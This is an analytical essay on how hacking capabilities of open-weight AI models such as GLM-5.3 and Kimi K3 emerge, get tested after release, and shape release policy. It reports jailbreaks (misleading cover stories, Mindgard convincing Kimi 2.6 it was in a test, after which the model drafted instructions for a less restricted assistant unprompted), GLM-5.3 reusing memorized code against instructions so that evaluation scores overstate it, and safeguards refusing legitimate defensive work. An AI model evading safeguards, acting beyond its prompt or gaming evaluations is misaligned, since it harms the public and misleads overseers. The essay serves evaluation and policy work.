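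### How a steady trend can produce a sudden jump

Kaplan described Mythos as the continuation of a smooth trend, and also as Anthropic's first model with elite hacking skill. Both can be true. A difficult attack has many steps, and a model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing n steps in a row is

P = pⁿ

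With 20 steps, a small improvement at each one changes the overall result enormously.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A tester who measures single steps sees steady progress from 80% to 99%, while one who runs only the complete attack sees almost no successes for a long time, then frequent ones. The formula is only a rough guide, because models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others.

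Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models found a much larger gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy than in their average scores. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% on individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws and 94% on simulated network attacks, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

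Averaging over many tests hides sudden jumps in individual capabilities. Suppose an index combines 100 tasks, and models go from failing to passing each one suddenly, but at different times. The index rises by about a point each time, so its trend looks smooth. That trend gives a good estimate of how many tasks models will pass next year, but a poor one of which tasks. This matters a great deal for safety, because the next task could be a harder mathematics problem or an attack on a hospital.

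Averages across benchmarks sometimes jump too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, examined Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The index had risen in a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored about eight points above Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the previous rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. The new rate is 67.4 points a year if the trend changed at Opus 4.6, but 28.8 if it changed one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the starting point, it should not be used to predict the next model.

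Observers also disagreed about whether Mythos had broken the trend. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that Claude models had gone from trailing OpenAI's to narrowly leading them, so progress across the industry had not sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought it fairer to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models, a comparison that does show a break. He attributed the break to Anthropic having worked out how to train a larger model usefully.

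If Mowshowitz is right, outside developers may see a similar jump when they learn to train models of that size, and a forecast based on their recent progress would miss it. GLM-5.3 shows that they can also make such a jump without a larger model.

### Why the forecasts don't name a developer

None of these studies forecasts which developer will reach a capability next. The statistical methods leave developers out by design, since a trend line uses the best model available at each date, whoever made it, and the lag describes the best open-weight model at the time. A forecaster trying to predict Z.ai's next model would have only a handful of earlier releases to work from.

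The most useful information is also private. GLM-5.3's advance came from decisions about which tasks to train the model on and for how long. Nobody outside Z.ai could observe those decisions, and even the people making them did not foresee the result. Developers also decide whether to release a model at all. In August, Anthropic was using an internal model, which it called Model 2, heavily for its own work and had no plan to release it.

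The lead in hacking among open-weight developers also changes quickly. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot could each plausibly claim it at some point in 2026. A forecast that one of the three would publish a much better hacking model by the end of the summer would have been right, but predicting which one would have been close to guesswork.

A short list of developers may be enough for an agency that wants to test models before release. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before the scheduled release of its weights, and they could ask every developer on the list to allow the same testing. No equivalent list exists for people who modify models or build scaffolds. A forecaster trying to predict who would set the next ARC-AGI-2 record would have had no particular reason to watch Land.

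## What is found only after release

When a developer doesn't report a dangerous capability and nobody has forecast it, outsiders have to find it by testing the released model. According to CAISI, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or how easily attackers could hijack it. People outside the company learned about these only when others tested the model.

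### How long the first outside tests took

The table covers three Chinese open-weight models that each led at hacking when they came out. It counts the first substantial test of hacking ability by a government or a leading lab. It leaves out narrower tests by security companies such as Semgrep, some of which may have come earlier.

| Model | First access for outsiders | Weights published | First substantial outside result | Delay after the weights |
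|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June at the latest | 16 June | 8 July (CAISI) | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, through a hosted service | Due by 27 July | 23 July (UK AISI and CAISI) | None: 4 days before the deadline |
| GLM-5.3 | Mid-August, for selected security companies | About 28 August | Late September (Anthropic) | About a month |

The release date for GLM-5.3's weights is inferred from Z.ai's announcement on 14 August, reported by Axios, that it would hold them back for two weeks. The 22 days for GLM-5.2 end on 8 July, when CAISI finished its assessment. The public probably waited at least 31 days for it, because the published version gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July.

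Outside testing used to take much longer. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's R1 at the end of September 2025, more than eight months after DeepSeek released its weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI did the work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires federal testing of leading Chinese models. The plan dates from July 2025, so CAISI had no such instruction when R1 came out.

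A month is still a long time for a model that hundreds of thousands of people may download and nobody can withdraw.

The first results also cover little besides hacking. CAISI's biology questions tested GLM-5.2's safeguards rather than its knowledge, and the joint test of K3 did not include biology.

### How testers reached Kimi K3 early

Moonshot offered K3 through a hosted service eleven days before the deadline for publishing the weights. During that time, outsiders could use the finished model but not download it. UK AISI and CAISI already had suitable tests and closed-model results for comparison, and they published their findings within a week.

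UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. AISI planned to run its full set of tests on K3 only after the weights were public. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. Doing so also keeps private test questions away from the developer, who could otherwise train the next model on them.

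The joint test doesn't seem to have affected the release. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the two institutes reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks, and Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. A licence gives little protection against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

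Four days' notice is of little use to a hospital or a power company. But the developer alone decides how long to wait between offering hosted access and releasing the weights. If Moonshot had waited two months, the institutes could have tested more of K3's abilities, and software companies could have used K3 to look for flaws in their products. Moonshot would have lost some of its lead by waiting, since a new open-weight model may be overtaken within weeks.

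Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 did less for the public, because Z.ai chose the testers and the first substantial outside result appeared about a month after the weights were released. A delay therefore helps the public much more if independent testers have access and are free to publish.

### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and compared it with its own Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

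Anthropic's comparison helps settle whether open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits. It is fairer than setting Z.ai's score beside CAISI's, because Anthropic tested both models itself. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but also in showing that its own models are ahead. GLM-5.3's weights were released a little under five months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems.

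Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two published flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model ran for eight hours, a person spent 20 minutes on the work, and the total cost was $20.40. Many organisations take weeks to install updates, so cheap exploits for published flaws may worry them more than rare exploits for unknown ones.

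GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone modified the model. It refused openly harmful requests but complied with 64% of them when Anthropic added a misleading cover story, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Anthropic also made a version with weaker refusals that kept most of the model's normal abilities.

Irregular published its own evaluation in October, using CyScenarioBench, its set of simulated attacks based on real incidents. In each scenario, a model has to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. Kimi K3 had been the first to complete any scenario, in August.

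Closed models did far better in separate evaluations. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve, though the sets differed. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If K3 was at about GPT-5.2's stage, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on these long attacks. That would fit AISI's finding that open-weight models lag further on long tasks than on short ones.

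Irregular also found a problem with how testers measure a model's ability to find flaws. It had inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had been helped by code it memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original file can compare it with the altered one, but it can't do this with a company's private code. The result probably overstates how well GLM-5.3 would find flaws in private code. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code in the same way, so the leading labs' own assessments could also overstate this ability.

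In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did. A tester who checked only the answers would have marked those runs as successes.

Outsiders sometimes find behaviour that nobody had set out to test. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, first persuading it that it was running in a safe testing environment. CBS News reports that the model then wrote instructions for a second AI assistant with fewer restrictions than its own. Mindgard was less concerned that the safeguards had failed, which is common, than that the model carried on without further prompting. It told Moonshot what it had found but had received no reply when CBS News published its article.

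### Gray Swan's tracker and the untested copies

Most outside evaluations cover one model at a time. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, tries to provide continuous coverage with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, the tracker had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, covering four catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five more general ones. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

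It also runs public competitions in which people try to get around models' safeguards. In the November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks, which cover 54 of the models, likewise measure how well safeguards resist attack, not how much a model knows about weapons. On the biological benchmark, 2.9% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 50 would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI can ban a user long before the 50th attempt, but nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model, who can also remove the refusals. A good score on this benchmark is therefore much less reassuring for an open-weight model.

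Modified copies are the largest gap in outside testing. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss was unusually thorough, but Özcan and colleagues found that people had since made hundreds of versions that don't refuse requests. In an October interview, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, put the number of uncensored models on Hugging Face at 15,000 (Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026)). CBS News had counted about 8,000, but it searched for a single word, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast the number is growing.

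None of the evaluations in this section covers those copies individually. Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3, and Gray Swan publishes one report per model. Like other chatbot tests, Gray Swan's benchmarks would not work on a protein or DNA model.

Testing all 15,000 copies would cost about $6.9 million if each got ten runs on AISI's simulated network, at the price of about $460 for ten runs with GLM-5.2. Most of that money would be wasted, because many copies are small models or near-duplicates, and removing refusals barely changes what a model can do. It would make more sense to test one uncensored version of each major model, then look for copies whose makers have added new skills. Those copies are harder to find, since a search for "abliterated" would miss a model that someone had trained on exploits and given an ordinary name. People can also keep their modified models private.

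### What misuse reports can show

Reports of misuse can reveal dangers that tests missed. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on systems it oversees. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own computers, the model's developer would have had no record of what they asked.

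Even with closed services, developers miss a lot of misuse. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said that since 2023 they had used the major AI systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and avoid detection. The interviews took place in 2025 and early 2026, so some of this use had gone on for years before the researcher heard about it. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, but the developers' monitoring evidently hadn't stopped it.

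How much the absence of reports tells us depends on how likely someone is to detect each case. If n people misuse a model and each has an independent chance d of being discovered, the probability that no case comes to light is

P(no reports) = (1 − d)ⁿ

Finding no misuse is weaker evidence of safety when misuse is harder to detect. If ten people misuse a closed service that catches 30% of such users, the chance of catching none of them is about 3%, so finding no misuse would be good evidence that fewer than ten people were misusing it. If ten people misuse a downloaded model and each has a 1% chance of being caught, the chance of catching none is about 90%, so finding no misuse would be almost meaningless. These detection rates are invented, but the real ones probably differ in the same direction. *Beyond the Binary* similarly warns against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse so far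 as evidence that open-weight models are safe.

There are a few documented cases of malware that uses open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands for collecting information from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to hackers working for Russian military intelligence. The next month, the security company ESET found ransomware that used gpt-oss to write its attack scripts, but this turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University.

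Both discoveries depended on someone obtaining a copy of the malware, which happened to contain its instructions to the model. An attacker who uses a model to plan an attack or write ordinary code leaves no such evidence in the finished program. We therefore can't infer from the known cases how common criminal use is, or whether criminals prefer open-weight models. These cases also date from 2025, when open-weight models were much worse at hacking than they are now.

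Testers can instead measure how much a model would help a terrorist who asked, as Tech Against Terrorism did in a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Almost a third of the models' responses would have given meaningful help, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, which argues that almost nobody else measures this. It also calls for developers to test how easily a model's refusals can be removed before they publish its weights, and for legal duties on companies that host open-weight models. Those duties would affect people who rent access to a model, but not those who run one on their own hardware.

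### Whether developers should publish the weights

Özcan and colleagues want models released in tiers. Developers would publish a model's weights only after a rigorous risk assessment, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. The K3 case suggests that there is time for at least some independent testing before release.

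The main difficulty is that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. A voluntary system fails if a single capable developer doesn't join. But only a few developers currently make the strongest open-weight models, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have both accepted some form of testing before release, so an agreement among them may be possible.

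SaferAI's Henry Papadatos goes further, saying that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly at all. This seems most practical in biology, where filtering the training data has shown promise. In hacking, a developer that followed this rule strictly might have to keep its best coding models closed.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They accepted that these models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. Many of the signatories make money from open-weight models or from the chips and cloud services that run them.

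Hugging Face's experience that month supports their argument. While the company was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models, safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack because they misclassified the work as an attempt to exploit a flaw. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims that the systems that stop one attack can also stop millions more, according to The Next Web.

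Papadatos considers that overstated. A ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. The Hugging Face case could also support giving defenders access to closed models with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI's Daybreak programme does. But a company has to be approved for such a programme before an attack, and the developer can withdraw its access at any time. A downloaded model is available immediately and keeps working, which matters in an emergency.

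Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claim that open-weight models make it easier to develop safeguards, and said he thought the opposite was at least as likely. The Next Web notes that Anthropic used to worry mainly about intellectual property and now gives safety as its main concern about open weights. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 support that concern, but the company would also gain customers if governments restricted its cheaper competitors.

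Some safety research needs access to model weights, and AISI says this includes some of its own. That is a good reply to Amodei's doubt, and a strong argument for publishing the weights of models that are useful to study and not especially dangerous. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, since developers could give trusted researchers access without publishing the weights.

These positions overlap more than they appear to in public argument. The companies' letter opposes prohibition, and Özcan and colleagues are asking for conditions. A rule that developers must offer independent testers hosted access for, say, 60 days before publishing the weights would set a condition without prohibiting release. It would have given AISI and CAISI time to test K3 properly, and would have produced a result for GLM-5.3 before its release. But the rule would achieve little if developers could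 ignore a bad result, and the two sides would probably disagree about who may stop a release.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Organisations can also prepare on the assumption that every dangerous capability will eventually be widely available. Casper assumes this because, in his experience, AI capabilities that can exist do spread. He thinks that for governments, managing the risk means making catastrophes less frequent and easier to recover from. AISI repeats the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter security standards for power grids and better screening of DNA orders.

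Preparing defenders doesn't depend on persuading any developer to delay. Its weakness is that defenders differ greatly in what they can do. A large software company can repair its own products quickly, while a small hospital depends on suppliers and may be running equipment that nobody updates any more. Preparing for biological threats is even slower, since it may require new laboratories, vaccines or stockpiles. Testing before release is still worthwhile, because slowing the spread of a capability by even a few months would give these organisations more time to prepare.

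*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, makes nine testable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the first such attack to involve biology, chemistry or hacking, and to rely on either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

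The expectation about the type of model is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If attackers used a closed model with strong safeguards, the leading labs' protections would be weaker than Casper believes. He thinks a developer that uses every available safeguard can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly. Not every developer does this. When the non-profit Far.ai examined Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject.

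Checking the prediction after an attack could be difficult. Investigators could ask the developer of a closed service for its records, but if the attackers ran an open-weight model themselves, investigators would need to find the computer, which the attackers might have destroyed. The first attack that investigators can firmly trace to an AI model could therefore involve a closed one, even if earlier attackers used open-weight models.
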